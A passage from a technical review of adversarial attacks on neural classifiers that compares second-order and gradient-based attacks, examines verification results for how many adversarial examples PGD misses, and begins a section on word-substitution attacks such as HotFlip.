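| Full Hessian of any smooth network, by differencing | 6,146 | 301,058 |
| Full Hessian of a ReLU classifier, from logit gradients | 11 | 1,001 |

Storing the Hessian is a problem only for large images. The Hessian for a CIFAR-10 image takes up 38 megabytes at four bytes per entry. Cinà and colleagues attacked these images in batches of 128 on graphics cards with 16 gigabytes of memory, and 128 Hessians would take up 4.8 gigabytes. The Hessian for an ImageNet photograph has 22.7 billion entries and takes up 91 gigabytes, so it would not fit on one of these cards. For a ReLU classifier, the photograph's logit gradients contain the same information and take up 0.6 gigabytes.

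Computing one full Hessian of a smooth network by differencing takes as many passes as about 150 runs of 20-step PGD on CIFAR-10, and about 7,500 runs on ImageNet. An attacker could use those passes to run PGD instead.

The Krylov-subspace attack avoids computing the full Hessian but still requires a lot of computation. Each iteration needs a gradient, an initial Hessian-vector product and then one product per direction. At the settings that Qian and colleagues recommend, this is equivalent to computing 67 to 119 gradients for a CIFAR-10 image, or three to six runs of 20-step PGD. For an ImageNet photograph, it is equivalent to 748 to 1,326 gradients, or 37 to 66 runs. The attacker also has to compute the products one after another, because each depends on the last, whereas PGD runs from different starting points can proceed in parallel.

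A second-order trust-region step computes one gradient, then does about as much computation again for each Hessian-vector product that the Lanczos algorithm uses. It therefore takes at least as much computation as two PGD steps.

### One Newton step against one gradient step

The simplest test of the Hessian replaces the gradient g in a one-step attack with H⁻¹g. Yao and colleagues tried this in their 2018 study of training batch sizes, using two undefended networks, one trained on CIFAR-10 and one on MNIST. Under ℓ∞ they stepped along the sign of each vector, with a budget of 0.02 on CIFAR-10 and 0.1 on MNIST. Under ℓ2 they stepped along the vector itself, with a budget of 1.2 on CIFAR-10 and 2.8 on MNIST. They computed H⁻¹g with the conjugate gradient method, which solves linear equations using Hessian-vector products. The table gives each network's accuracy under each attack.

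| Attack | Norm | CIFAR-10 | MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 79.46% | 99.32% |
| FGSM | ℓ∞ | 15.25% | 60.37% |
| Ten gradient-sign steps | ℓ∞ | 4.46% | 77.27% |
| One step along the sign of H⁻¹g | ℓ∞ | 29.64% | 82.04% |
| One step along g | ℓ2 | 12.37% | 14.32% |
| One step along H⁻¹g | ℓ2 | 22.93% | 33.21% |

The Hessian attack was weaker than its one-step gradient counterpart in all four comparisons, although it used more computation. Yao and colleagues' own measurements contradict their statement that second-order attacks do well on MNIST, though they may have meant that the attacks are useful for training. The MNIST network that they retrained on ℓ2 Hessian examples averaged 91.29% accuracy across the five attacks, second only to the network retrained on ℓ2 gradient examples, at 94.14%.

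The ten-step result on MNIST is also odd, because accuracy was higher after ten gradient steps than after one. Athalye and colleagues list this as a warning sign of a faulty attack. The one-step comparisons don't depend on this result.

Yao and colleagues offer two explanations for the weak results on CIFAR-10. They say the Hessian has very low rank, which causes numerical problems when a solver has to invert it. They also argue that an attacker should move towards the decision boundary instead of just maximising the loss.

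Inverting the Hessian seems to have made the attack worse. The conjugate gradient method normally starts from zero, which makes its first estimate of H⁻¹g a multiple of g. If Yao and colleagues started it that way, stopping after one iteration would have reproduced the gradient attacks, and the later iterations weakened the attack. The Newton direction also raises unlikely classes as much as likely ones, which wastes part of the perturbation budget even when the solver is exact.

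This is good evidence against taking one step along H⁻¹g, but weaker evidence against using the Hessian in general, because H⁻¹g is usually not the best step under a quadratic model.

### The trust-region comparison

The trust-region attack uses the quadratic model more sensibly. Yao and colleagues reported that it changed images by about as much as the Carlini–Wagner attack but took 1.02 seconds per image instead of 27.04 on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. On VGG-16, it was 37.5 times as fast. But both are ReLU networks, for which the attack leaves out the Hessian, so these speed-ups were achieved by a first-order method.

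Yao and colleagues tested the Hessian only on two CIFAR-10 networks with the smooth Swish activation, one fully connected and the other a version of AlexNet, an early convolutional network. They fixed the trust-region radius at 1 and recorded accuracy after each iteration.

| Iterations | Fully connected, gradient only | Fully connected, with Hessian | AlexNet, gradient only | AlexNet, with Hessian |
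|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62.4% | 62.4% | 76.6% | 76.6% |
| 1 | 47.63% | 47.84% | 51.51% | 50.96% |
| 2 | 33.70% | 33.37% | 28.17% | 26.97% |
| 3 | 22.24% | 21.49% | 12.45% | 10.73% |
| 4 | 13.76% | 13.30% | 5.53% | 4.11% |
| 5 | 8.13% | 7.39% | 2.61% | 1.79% |
| 10 | 0.27% | 0.20% | 0.46% | 0.44% |

The Hessian helped in 19 of the 20 comparisons across ten iterations and two networks. The exception was the first iteration on the fully connected network. The largest gain was 1.72 percentage points, at the third iteration on AlexNet.

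The comparison gives both methods the same number of iterations, though, and a second-order iteration takes at least twice as much computation as a first-order one. At every point in the experiment, one extra first-order iteration lowered accuracy more than adding the Hessian did. On AlexNet, three second-order iterations left 10.73% accuracy and took at least as much computation as six gradients, while six first-order iterations left 1.33%.

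Yao and colleagues acknowledge that their method is computationally intensive and suggest that a more efficient solver would help. But it would still need at least one Hessian-vector product per iteration, so it couldn't reverse the result here.

### The Krylov attack on defended networks

A stronger attack can show little advantage on undefended networks. Qian and colleagues also tested their Krylov attack on adversarially trained networks. Their reported results are the best of any second-order attack described here. The table gives accuracies for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. TRADES is a form of adversarial training that also penalises differences between the network's predictions on clean and attacked images. SOAR adds a training penalty based on a second-order Taylor approximation of the loss.

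| Training method | 20-step PGD | AutoAttack | Krylov attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD examples | 42.86% | 40.59% | 38.19% |
| TRADES | 45.38% | 41.34% | 40.26% |
| SOAR | 56.06% | 19.66% | 35.45% |
| Krylov examples | 54.72% | 45.98% | 49.27% |

The Krylov attack beat PGD in all four rows, but Qian and colleagues didn't give the two attacks equal computation. A single Krylov iteration at their recommended settings uses more gradients than the whole PGD run. They report that their attack needs fewer than four iterations to compete with 7 or 20 iterations of PGD. Three Krylov iterations use about 200 to 360 gradients, 10 to 18 times as many as 20 iterations of PGD.

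The comparison with AutoAttack is more favourable to the Krylov attack because AutoAttack also uses a lot of computation. On the network trained on PGD examples, accuracy was 2.4 percentage points lower under the Krylov attack than under AutoAttack. The difference was 3.5 points on a larger network, a WideResNet, and more than 8 points on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, where accuracy was 40.31% under the Krylov attack and 48.66% under AutoAttack.

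These would be large improvements, given that the ensembles of Scionis and colleagues only roughly matched AutoAttack under ℓ∞. If curvature adds several points, gradient attacks are missing many adversarial examples on standard defences.

The Krylov attack reduced accuracy more than AutoAttack did on eight of the 14 CIFAR-10 networks. But AutoAttack was clearly stronger on the SOAR network and on the network trained on Krylov examples. Qian and colleagues mention only the SOAR networks as exceptions.

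Other numbers in the same study are hard to explain. On MNIST, FGSM at 8/255 reduced Qian and colleagues' undefended ResNet-18 to 0.07% accuracy. In the batch-size study by Yao and colleagues, FGSM with more than three times that budget left an undefended MNIST network at 60.37%. The architectures differ, but the gap is very large. Qian and colleagues' PGD-trained ResNet-18 also classified only 86.34% of clean MNIST digits correctly, whereas Mądry and colleagues reached 98.8% while training against a far larger budget.

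Their measurements of image quality raise a similar doubt. They used the peak signal-to-noise ratio, which is higher when the change to an image is smaller. FGSM moves nearly every value by the full 8/255, which gives about 30 decibels, but they report 74.7 for CIFAR-10. Mixing up pixel scales could produce a figure that high. Such a mistake may affect only the quality measurement, but in an attack it would change the budget.

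An independent test with a fixed number of passes would be needed before treating the Krylov results as evidence that curvature beats AutoAttack.

### An attack that averages gradients over noise

Li, Chen and colleagues (2019) report the most dramatic result in this literature in *On Norm-Agnostic Robustness of Adversarial Training*. They trained MNIST networks on attacks under one norm and tested them under another. For a network trained on ℓ∞ PGD examples, accuracy was 92.8% under ordinary PGD with an ℓ2 budget of 4.0 and 0.0% under their "second-order" attack.

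Li and colleagues assume that adversarial training makes the loss so flat around each image that the gradient nearly vanishes. They therefore look for the leading eigenvector of the Hessian with one round of power iteration, as in virtual adversarial training. This means computing the gradient at x+d for a small random d.

A single random d gives a noisy estimate, so they average over many:

step direction ∝ average of ∇L(x+d), with d drawn from Gaussian noise

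They then take ordinary PGD steps along this averaged gradient. But the averaging removes the Hessian. To second order in the loss, the gradient at a nearby point is

∇L(x+d) ≈ g + Hd

The noise has mean zero, so Hd averages to zero and only g remains. If the loss were exactly quadratic, the averaged gradient would equal the ordinary gradient for any H, and the attack would be plain PGD. With a finite number of draws, some of Hd remains by chance, but it shrinks as the number of draws grows. If the gradient were zero, averaging would cancel the Hd term that power iteration relies on.

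The attack is PGD on a smoothed loss. Its advantage over plain PGD has to come from the gradient changing over the width of the noise in ways that a quadratic model can't describe, as it does at kinks in a ReLU network.

The results on other networks help to explain when this matters. The table gives accuracy under ℓ2 attacks with a budget of 4.0.

| Training | PGD | Averaged-gradient attack |
|---|---|---|
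| ℓ∞ PGD examples | 92.8% | 0.0% |
| TRADES with ℓ∞ examples | 91.7% | 3.2% |
| Alternating ℓ2 and ℓ∞ PGD examples | 73.2% | 18.3% |
| ℓ2 PGD examples | 97.0% | 96.6% |
| Ensemble training with ℓ∞ examples | 65.3% | 65.8% |

Ensemble training uses adversarial examples made against several other networks, so the network can't learn to resist attacks just by making its own gradients less useful to an attacker. Averaging gave no improvement on the network trained this way.

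Li and colleagues read the results as support for using second derivatives. In their view, PGD training can end in a "degenerate global minimum", where the loss is low at the examples that the training attack finds but high elsewhere in the budget. During the attacks, they found much smaller gradients on the TRADES network than on an ordinary one. Their own attack reached points with larger gradients.

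Gradient masking explains the same observations without curvature. The gradients close to the image carry little useful information, and adding noise lets the attacker sample better ones further away. PGD normalises gradients before each step, so small gradients stop it only if they also point in poor directions or are exactly zero. Both explanations accept that the plain gradient fails on this network, but they differ on what fixes it. I think masking is a much better explanation, because averaging cancels the Hessian term.

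A badly tuned PGD baseline could also produce a large gap, but then it would be harder to explain why PGD did as well as the new attack on the ensemble-trained network. A gradient-free attack with the same ℓ2 budget would be a useful check.

The effect did not appear on CIFAR-10. Li and colleagues suggest that the larger number of inputs makes it hard for training to reach even a degenerate minimum. If masking causes the effect, its absence on CIFAR-10 is unsurprising, because adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks usually have informative gradients. Qian and colleagues tested an earlier version of the attack on their ResNet-18 trained on PGD examples, under ℓ∞ at 8/255. The attack reduced accuracy to 40.32%, compared with 42.86% for PGD and 40.59% for AutoAttack. This is a modest gain over PGD for an attack that averages several gradients at every step.

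The ℓ2 budget of 4.0 is also large for MNIST, since it lets an attacker turn 16 black pixels fully white. Li and colleagues acknowledge this concern and report that with a budget of 2.0, the attack reduced accuracy to 41.04%, which is still a serious failure for a defended MNIST network.

The experiment does weaken the conjecture by Mądry and colleagues that no attack using only gradients will do significantly better than PGD. Li and colleagues' attack uses only gradients, and on two of these networks it found adversarial examples for nearly every image on which PGD had failed.

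### Why researchers kept using gradients

On undefended networks, PGD already succeeded on almost every image, so researchers had little reason to look for a stronger attack. A second-order attack could still find smaller perturbations, but the success rate at a fixed budget doesn't measure that improvement.

The amount of computation matters more in adversarial training, which repeats the attack on every batch. Qian and colleagues trained for 300 passes over the data. With CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images and seven PGD steps per image, that takes 105 million input gradients. Replacing the seven steps with one Krylov iteration at the recommended settings would take between 1.0 and 1.8 billion.

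A better attack can sometimes be worth the extra computation when its examples are used for training. In their trust-region work, Yao and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with very large batches, and its final accuracy on clean images was 87.79% with trust-region examples and 84.32% with FGSM examples. They considered the Carlini–Wagner attack infeasible for this purpose because it was about 15 times slower. The trust-region attack they used was again first-order, so it was useful because it made better use of each gradient.

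The evidence on training with Hessian examples is mixed. Qian and colleagues report that a ResNet-18 trained on Krylov examples had 45.98% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 40.59% for one trained on PGD examples, and was also more accurate on clean images. In Yao and colleagues' batch-size study, however, the two CIFAR-10 networks retrained on Hessian examples averaged 49.71% and 52.19% accuracy under five attacks, while the three retrained on gradient examples averaged between 59% and 63%. Yao and colleagues generated the test examples against the original network, so their results measure resistance to transferred attacks, not white-box ones. Neither study compared training methods using equal amounts of computation.

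Gradient attacks are also easier to implement. Every deep-learning library already computes gradients for training, so an attacker only has to request the derivative with respect to the image as well. A Hessian-based attack also needs either a second round of differentiation or a carefully chosen differencing step, and then a solver that can handle a nearly singular matrix. For the margin loss on a ReLU network, the resulting Hessian is all zeros.

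Shared benchmarks then made gradient attacks easier to improve. In *AttackBench*, Cinà and colleagues tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks, taken from six public libraries and the original developers' code. They ran all 102 on five CIFAR-10 networks and 35 of them on four ImageNet networks, with a limit of 2,000 passes per image. That makes 650 experiments, although they report 815.

Each attack receives an optimality score. The smallest successful perturbation that any attack found for each image determines the lowest known accuracy at each perturbation budget. An attack scores 100% if it matches that accuracy at every budget and 0% if it finds no successful perturbation within the range of budgets. Under ℓ∞ on CIFAR-10, Auto-PGD scored 97.5%, using 1,530 passes on average. FGSM, with a search for the best step size, scored 62.9% using 60 passes. On ImageNet, the version of Auto-PGD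 that targets several wrong classes in turn scored 99.2%.

These high scores mean that the best single attack nearly matches all the tested attacks combined. They do not account for adversarial examples that every gradient attack misses, because Cinà and colleagues benchmarked only gradient-based attacks.

The benchmark also helps explain why attack developers worked on things other than curvature. Most of the best attacks normalise the gradient, and none of the top-ranked ones uses a fixed step size. A decreasing step size provides some of the benefit an attacker might want from curvature, without extra computation.

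Implementation details mattered even more. Under ℓ∞ on ImageNet, the original Auto-PGD code, which maximised cross-entropy, scored 39.1%, while another library's version, which used the DLR loss, scored 97.0%. On CIFAR-10 under ℓ1, the score fell from 90.9% to about 26% in a library that used five random starts instead of one, because the restarts used up the allowed passes. Optimality and accuracy are different measures, but with gaps this large, a careless comparison could easily hide a one- or two-point advantage for the Hessian or produce a false one.

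A second-order attack could compete under the same rules. The Krylov attack gets its Hessian-vector products by differencing gradients, so the benchmark's existing counter would count its passes correctly. A limit of 2,000 passes would allow 8 to 14 iterations on a CIFAR-10 image at the recommended settings, but at most one on an ImageNet photograph. On a ReLU classifier with ten classes, the same limit would be enough to compute the exact Hessian at 181 points.

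Cinà and colleagues compared only gradient attacks and planned to add gradient-free ones next. The 2026 ensembles of Scionis and colleagues also contain only gradient attacks. Researchers therefore have precise comparisons among gradient attacks, but no equally precise measurement of how a well-implemented second-order attack performs with the same amount of computation.

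## How much gradient attacks miss compared with exact search

A successful attack proves that an image is vulnerable, but an attack can also fail on a vulnerable image, so the accuracy a network keeps under attack is an upper bound on its true robust accuracy. A verifier gives a lower bound, which is the share of images for which it can prove that no change within the budget alters the label.

Fast verifiers replace the set of outputs an attacker can reach with a larger set of a simpler shape. If no output in the larger set changes the label, then no output in the true set does either, as *Provable defenses against adversarial examples via the convex outer adversarial polytope* (2017) explains. But the larger set can contain a label change that the true set doesn't, so a fast verifier leaves some robust images unproven. A complete verifier, given enough time, returns either a proof or an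 adversarial example for every image. Comparing its results with PGD's gives the number of vulnerable images that PGD missed. An attack that used second derivatives could find at most that many more, because the verifier has proved that the other images PGD failed on are robust.

### Why exact search is hard

Within one linear region, finding the worst input is a linear program, which computers solve quickly. But a hundred ReLUs that could each be on or off give about 10³⁰ possible patterns. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) notes that splitting into cases one ReLU at a time can take exponentially many linear programs.

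*Reluplex* (2017), which introduced an early verifier, states that checking even simple properties of these networks is NP-complete. A benchmark in Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, shows where the difficulty comes from, because it turns logic puzzles into networks. Each puzzle is a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and the task is to find true and false values that satisfy all of them. Nobody knows a method that avoids exponential time on the worst puzzles. With 1 for true and 0 for false, this clause holds exactly when

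ReLU(1 − A − B − (1 − C)) = 0

One ReLU per clause can therefore check the puzzle. Two more per variable can check that each input is 0 or 1, because x − ReLU(2x − 1) is zero when x is 0 or 1 and positive in between. Anyone who can always find an input that passes both checks can solve every such puzzle.

Therefore, no polynomial-time attack can succeed on every vulnerable network unless P = NP. This limit applies to Hessian-based attacks as well as PGD. But we can infer little about typical cases from the worst case. In the competition, four of the 13 tools solved all 100 puzzles, which had up to 100 variables.

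### Encoding one ReLU

A mixed-integer program is a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, used one to verify networks. Suppose a ReLU has input r, known to lie between l and u, and output s. With a switch a that must be 0 or 1, the constraints are

s ≥ 0 and s ≥ r

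s ≤ u·a

s ≤ r − l(1 − a)

If a is 0, the second line forces s to be 0. If a is 1, the third line and s ≥ r together force s to equal r. A solver then looks for an input within the budget that gives a wrong class the highest logit.

If a may take any value between 0 and 1, the problem becomes an ordinary linear program, which is much faster to solve but allows outputs the network can't produce. In the earlier two-input example, the second unit's input ranges from −1.0 to 0.6 under a budget of 0.4. At an input of −0.2 its true output is 0, but the relaxed constraints allow anything up to 0.3.

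A unit stays on throughout the budget if l is at least 0 and stays off if u is at most 0, so in either case it needs no switch. Tjeng and colleagues could handle large networks because most units need no switch. In a CIFAR-10 residual network with 107,496 ReLUs, only 1,906 on average could change state within a budget of 8/255. Tight values of l and u also make the search much faster. On one MNIST network, replacing them with a single symmetric bound raised the average time per image from 3.5 seconds to 77 minutes.

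### The smallest possible change

Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, measured how close the Carlini–Wagner attack comes to the smallest change that fools a network. Their MNIST network had fewer than 100 hidden units and was 97% accurate. They tested ten images against all nine wrong labels, for 90 cases. Starting from the attack's result, they used Reluplex to search for closer adversarial examples, and binary search to narrow the smallest distance to within 0.001.

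| Network | Norm | Cases finished | Carlini–Wagner distance | Smallest distance | Average reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | ℓ∞ | 38 of 90 | 0.042 | 0.038 | 11.6% |
| Adversarially trained | ℓ∞ | 81 of 90 | 0.211 | 0.193 | 11.6% |
| Adversarially trained | ℓ1 | 64 of 90 | 6.44 | 6.36 | 6.3% |

Only six cases finished for the ordinary network under ℓ1. Carlini and colleagues read the results as supporting the idea that first-order attacks are "universal". The attack also estimated the defence's effect almost correctly. On 35 cases that finished for both networks under ℓ∞, adversarial training increased the smallest distance by a factor of 4.2 and the distance found by the attack by a factor of 4.3.

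In many cases the attack did much worse than its average, and the closest adversarial example was 30% or 40% nearer than the one it found. For one digit on the adversarially trained network, exact search improved on the attack by 21% to 47%, depending on the target label. In the worst cases, gradient descent had started in a direction away from the closest example and converged to a worse local minimum. Starting with a small step towards the closest example fixed this, but small random steps helped little.

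So the attack had no direction to follow at the start. Carlini and colleagues didn't test whether curvature would have provided one. That seems doubtful, because the Hessian doesn't capture kinks.

### Counting the images that PGD misses

Tjeng and colleagues compared PGD with exact search at a fixed perturbation budget, using the full MNIST and CIFAR-10 test sets and a limit of 20 minutes per image. The table gives the percentage of test images each network got wrong. The last column, calculated from those percentages, is the share of vulnerable images that PGD missed, excluding images the network misclassified without an attack. Ranges appear where the solver ran out of time on some images.

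| Network | ReLUs | Budget (ℓ∞) | No attack | PGD | Exact search | Missed by PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, trained for verification | 4,804 | 0.1 | 1.89 | 4.11 | 4.38 | 11% |
| MNIST, trained for verification | 4,804 | 0.2 | 4.23 | 9.54 | 10.68 | 18% |
| MNIST, trained for verification | 4,804 | 0.3 | 11.40 | 22.70 | 25.79 | 21% |
| MNIST, trained for verification | 4,804 | 0.4 | 26.13 | 39.22 | 48.98 | 43% |
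| MNIST, trained on PGD examples | 400 | 0.1 | 4.02 | 9.03 | 9.74 | 12% |
| MNIST, trained on PGD examples | 4,804 | 0.1 | 0.96 | 4.10 | 4.21–7.21 | 3–50% |
| CIFAR-10, trained for verification | 6,244 | 2/255 | 39.14 | 48.23 | 49.84–50.20 | 15–18% |
| CIFAR-10, trained for verification | 107,496 | 8/255 | 72.93 | 76.52 | 77.29–77.60 | 18–23% |

At the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255, a perfect attack would have lowered accuracy by at most 1.1 percentage points more than PGD did. The gap was nearly ten points on MNIST at 0.4, but that budget lets the attacker move every pixel by 40% of its range.

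PGD nearly always succeeded when the closest adversarial example was much nearer than the budget ε, but its success rate fell sharply as that distance approached ε, probably because fewer starting points then lead to an adversarial example. Tjeng and colleagues point out that someone could exploit this by training a network to have as many adversarial examples as possible just inside the budget, so that it looks robust under PGD.

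The analysis of these misses used PGD with a single random start per image. More starts, or a stronger combination of attacks such as AutoAttack, would probably have found some of the missed adversarial examples without using the Hessian.

### Branch and bound

Newer verifiers avoid most on/off patterns by splitting only where they have to. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) describes the basic loop:

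1. Relax the network and compute a lower bound on the margin within the budget.
2. If the bound is positive, the image is robust. Stop.
3. If the input that gives the lowest value is a real adversarial example, stop.
4. Otherwise pick a ReLU that could be on or off, create one sub-problem for each state, and repeat the loop for both.

In the two-input example with a budget of 0.33, the true lowest margin is 0.08, so the input is robust, but the relaxed bound is −0.12. That bound comes from the corner (0.53, 0.43), where the relaxation gives the first unit its exact output but gives the second an output of 0.23 instead of 0. A verifier that splits the unit with the largest error would therefore split the second one.

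| Units fixed | Lower bound on the margin |
|---|---|
| None | −0.12 |
| Second off | 0.34 |
| Second on | −0.10 |
| Second on, first off | 0.98 |
| Second on, first on | 0.08 |

The second, fourth and fifth rows cover every possibility, and all three bounds are positive, so the proof is complete. In a network with thousands of undecided units, the rule for choosing the next unit largely determines how many sub-problems the verifier has to solve.

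With a budget of 0.4, the first relaxed bound is −0.45, at the input (−0.2, 0.5). This input is the adversarial example that PGD could not reach from the clean input, and the relaxation finds it before any splitting. The verifier in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (2023) also looks for counterexamples by running the network on the inputs that produce its lower bounds.

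Verifiers still use gradients to search for attacks and to tighten their bounds. *IBP Regularization for Verified Adversarial Robustness via Branch-and-Bound* (2022) attacks each image with a version of FGSM that uses repeated steps and momentum. It tries many settings, because one successful attack removes the need to attempt a proof. Gradients can also tighten bounds on a ReLU's output. For any slope α between 0 and 1, the line αr never rises above the ReLU's output for input r, so every such α gives a valid bound, but some give tighter bounds than others. The verifier α,β-CROWN improves its bounds by gradient ascent (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, 2025). If gradient ascent stops at a poor local maximum, the bound is looser but still correct.

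### Using exact search as an attack

*A Branch and Bound Framework for Stronger Adversarial Attacks of ReLU Networks* uses branch and bound to look for adversarial examples that strong gradient attacks miss. Because an attacker doesn't need to prove that no adversarial example exists, the search can skip unpromising sub-problems and stop at the first example it finds.

Croce and Hein (2018), in *A randomized gradient-free attack on ReLU networks*, searched linear regions directly. Their attack found smaller changes than Carlini–Wagner on most of the 18 models tested, but the average improvement was never more than about 9%. That is close to the 12% that Carlini and colleagues measured with proofs.

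SoundnessBench, one of the 2026 competition's benchmarks, is a harder test for gradient attacks. It uses small networks deliberately built so that PGD misses some of their adversarial examples. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 45 of the 60 problems, and a tool called Vibecheck found them for 39. Exact search can therefore find adversarial examples that PGD misses, but these networks were synthetic, so the results don't show how often ordinary training produces networks like them.

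### What verifiers left undecided in 2026

α,β-CROWN won the competition in both 2025 and 2026. For the 2026 edition, Konstantin Kaulen also used it on six convolutional networks trained to be provably robust, with 10,000 test images each and a limit of 1,000 seconds per image.

| Dataset and budget | Network | Clean accuracy | Proven robust | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
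| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

TinyImageNet is a set of small photographs in 200 classes. If the verifier found a counterexample for every image it neither proved robust nor left undecided, the last column gives the whole gap between verified and attacked accuracy. The true robust accuracy of the standard CIFAR-10 network at 8/255 would then lie between 35.49% and 36.83%, so no attack, first-order or otherwise, could lower the upper figure by more than 1.34 points.

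The most direct evidence about gradients comes from a benchmark of two small vision transformers. It excludes every CIFAR-10 image on which PGD succeeded at a budget of 1/255, using 100 steps and 1,000 restarts. It also excludes images that were very easy to verify, and keeps 200 of the rest. None of the six tools that returned results found an adversarial example. α,β-CROWN proved that 123 of the images were robust and left 77 undecided. ACT, another tool, returned proofs for all 200, but the set contains no known adversarial examples that could reveal a false proof.

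Most of the undecided images are probably robust, because better tools run on the same problems produce many more proofs of robustness but few more counterexamples. On 200 images from CIFAR-100, a dataset with 100 classes, α,β-CROWN produced 39 more proofs than the tool PyRAT but only two more counterexamples. On TinyImageNet, Vibecheck produced 64 more proofs than PyRAT and four more counterexamples. The images that no tool can decide could still be less robust than this pattern suggests.

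Verifiers also make mistakes. The organisers penalised one result from α,β-CROWN in the main track and 94 from another leading tool, NeuralSAT. Rounding in ordinary computer arithmetic also adds some ambiguity, because it can change the label of an input that lies almost exactly on a decision boundary.

### Where exact answers stop

A network's total size is a poor guide to whether a verifier can handle it. The 2026 competition included VGG-16, an ImageNet classifier with 138 million parameters, and α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties tested. Some allowed changes to a single pixel and others to all 150,528 input values. The number of units the budget leaves undecided matters more, and it depends on the budget and on how the network was trained.

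At the budgets normally used to compare attacks, verifiers reach their limit much earlier. They could settle most images for seven-layer convolutional networks and for residual networks about the size of ResNet-18, but these networks were specially trained. For the transformers, which had two or three layers and were about 60% accurate on clean images, the competition's winning tool left more than a third of the selected images undecided at a budget of only 1/255. None of the competition's classifiers was a full-size network trained on PGD examples at 8/255, the kind researchers usually use to compare gradient attacks.

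*Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) points out that branch and bound works for any network whose outputs we can bound, not only ReLU networks. This is why researchers can try to verify transformers with it, though good bounds are harder to get for attention than for a ReLU.

### Whether the verified networks are representative

These comparisons cover small networks, many of which were trained to be easy to verify, and such networks may also be easy to attack. Tjeng and colleagues tested two MNIST networks with the same architecture and found the one trained for verification much easier to verify. It averaged 121 undecided units per image and took 3.5 seconds, while the one trained on PGD examples averaged 546 and took 136 seconds. The solver left 3% of the PGD-trained network's images unresolved, so PGD's miss rate on it could be anywhere from 3% to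 50%. The comparison is therefore least informative for networks like this one, which are the kind people most want to know about.

Networks trained for verification can also classify poorly. The large residual network in the earlier table misclassified 73% of unmodified CIFAR-10 images, compared with 13% for the PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues.

It is less clear that training a network for verification makes PGD's results look closer to those of exact search. Among the results that exact search settled, PGD's worst was on a network trained this way, where it missed 43%. On the small PGD-trained network where exact search settled every image, PGD missed 12%, about the same as on a verification-trained network at the same budget.

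Another experiment by Tjeng and colleagues suggests that most unresolved images go unresolved because the verifier is weak. For one MNIST network, the verifier left 16.5% of images unresolved. They then set the smallest 80% of the network's first-layer weights and a quarter of its second-layer weights to zero, which barely changed its accuracy but made it easier to verify. The unresolved share fell to 3.2%, while the share of images known to be vulnerable or misclassified rose only from 14.4% to 15.0%. If the two networks are as similar as their accuracy suggests, most of the images unresolved in the original network were robust.

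We can't measure how much gradient attacks miss on large models trained in the usual way. Fast verifiers don't solve this, because their bounds are weak on networks that weren't trained for them. Even on MNIST networks with 40 to 60 hidden units, Tjeng and colleagues found that the best fast bound under ℓ∞ was less than half the true distance to the nearest adversarial example. For a full-size ImageNet classifier, accuracy under a gradient attack is therefore an upper bound on robust accuracy, with no useful lower bound. The isolated maxima of the loss that Mądry and colleagues could not rule out with random restarts may still exist.

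## Text and tabular data: inputs that cannot change continuously

PGD depends on small steps, which images allow because a pixel value can shift by a few levels out of 255. A word can only be replaced with a different word. Many table columns are also categorical, such as a card type that must be either Visa or Mastercard. If gradients are enough only because images can change gradually, gradient attacks should do much worse on text and tabular data.

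A neural network represents each word as a list of numbers called an embedding, and an attacker can differentiate the loss with respect to those numbers. But a small step from the embedding of "good" along the gradient ends at a vector that belongs to no word, so the attacker cannot enter it as text. *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* (2018), a survey, points out that there is also no obvious way to measure how far apart two sentences are. Replacing "good" with "bad" in a film review changes only one word but reverses the meaning, so a classifier that then changes its label is correct.

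### Using the gradient to rank substitutions

Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, used the gradient only to choose among real substitutions. Let a be the current word, b its replacement, e_a and e_b their embeddings, and g the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding at that position. The score for the substitution is

estimated change in loss = g·(e_b − e_a)

This is the first-order Taylor term, with δ replaced by the full change from one word to the other. One forward and one backward pass give g at every position, which is enough to score every possible substitution. Testing each one-character change exactly would take 13,800 forward passes for a text of 200 characters and an alphabet of 70.

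HotFlip mainly attacks classifiers that read text one character at a time. To change several characters, it uses a beam search, which keeps the ten most promising edited texts, recomputes the gradient for each and tries further changes to each. When HotFlip could change up to 10% of the characters in a news story, it made a four-topic classifier choose the wrong topic with at least 90% confidence on more than 90% of the stories. Changing "mood" to "mooP" made the classifier relabel a story about Soweto from world news to science and technology. People's accuracy on the altered texts fell by only 1.8 percentage points.

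Ebrahimi and colleagues also compared training on these real edits with training on small changes to the embeddings that match no real character. The attack succeeded on 98.2% of texts against the original network, 87.4% after training on embedding changes, and 69.3% after training on real edits. The test favoured training on real edits because it used the same kind of edit, but the result still suggests that continuous changes are a poor substitute for real ones.

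The linear score can rank substitutions wrongly, so *Imitation Attacks and Defenses for Black-box Machine Translation Systems* (2020) runs the 50 best-scoring candidates through the network and keeps the one with the best actual loss.

### A three-word example

Suppose a classifier labels the review "a fine film" as positive, and the attacker may replace "fine" with "decent" or "passable". The embeddings have two numbers each, all invented, and the other two words stay fixed. The margin depends on the middle word's embedding e:

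m(e) = e₁ − ReLU(e₂)

At "fine" the ReLU is off, so the gradient of the margin is (1, 0). The attacker wants the margin to fall below zero.

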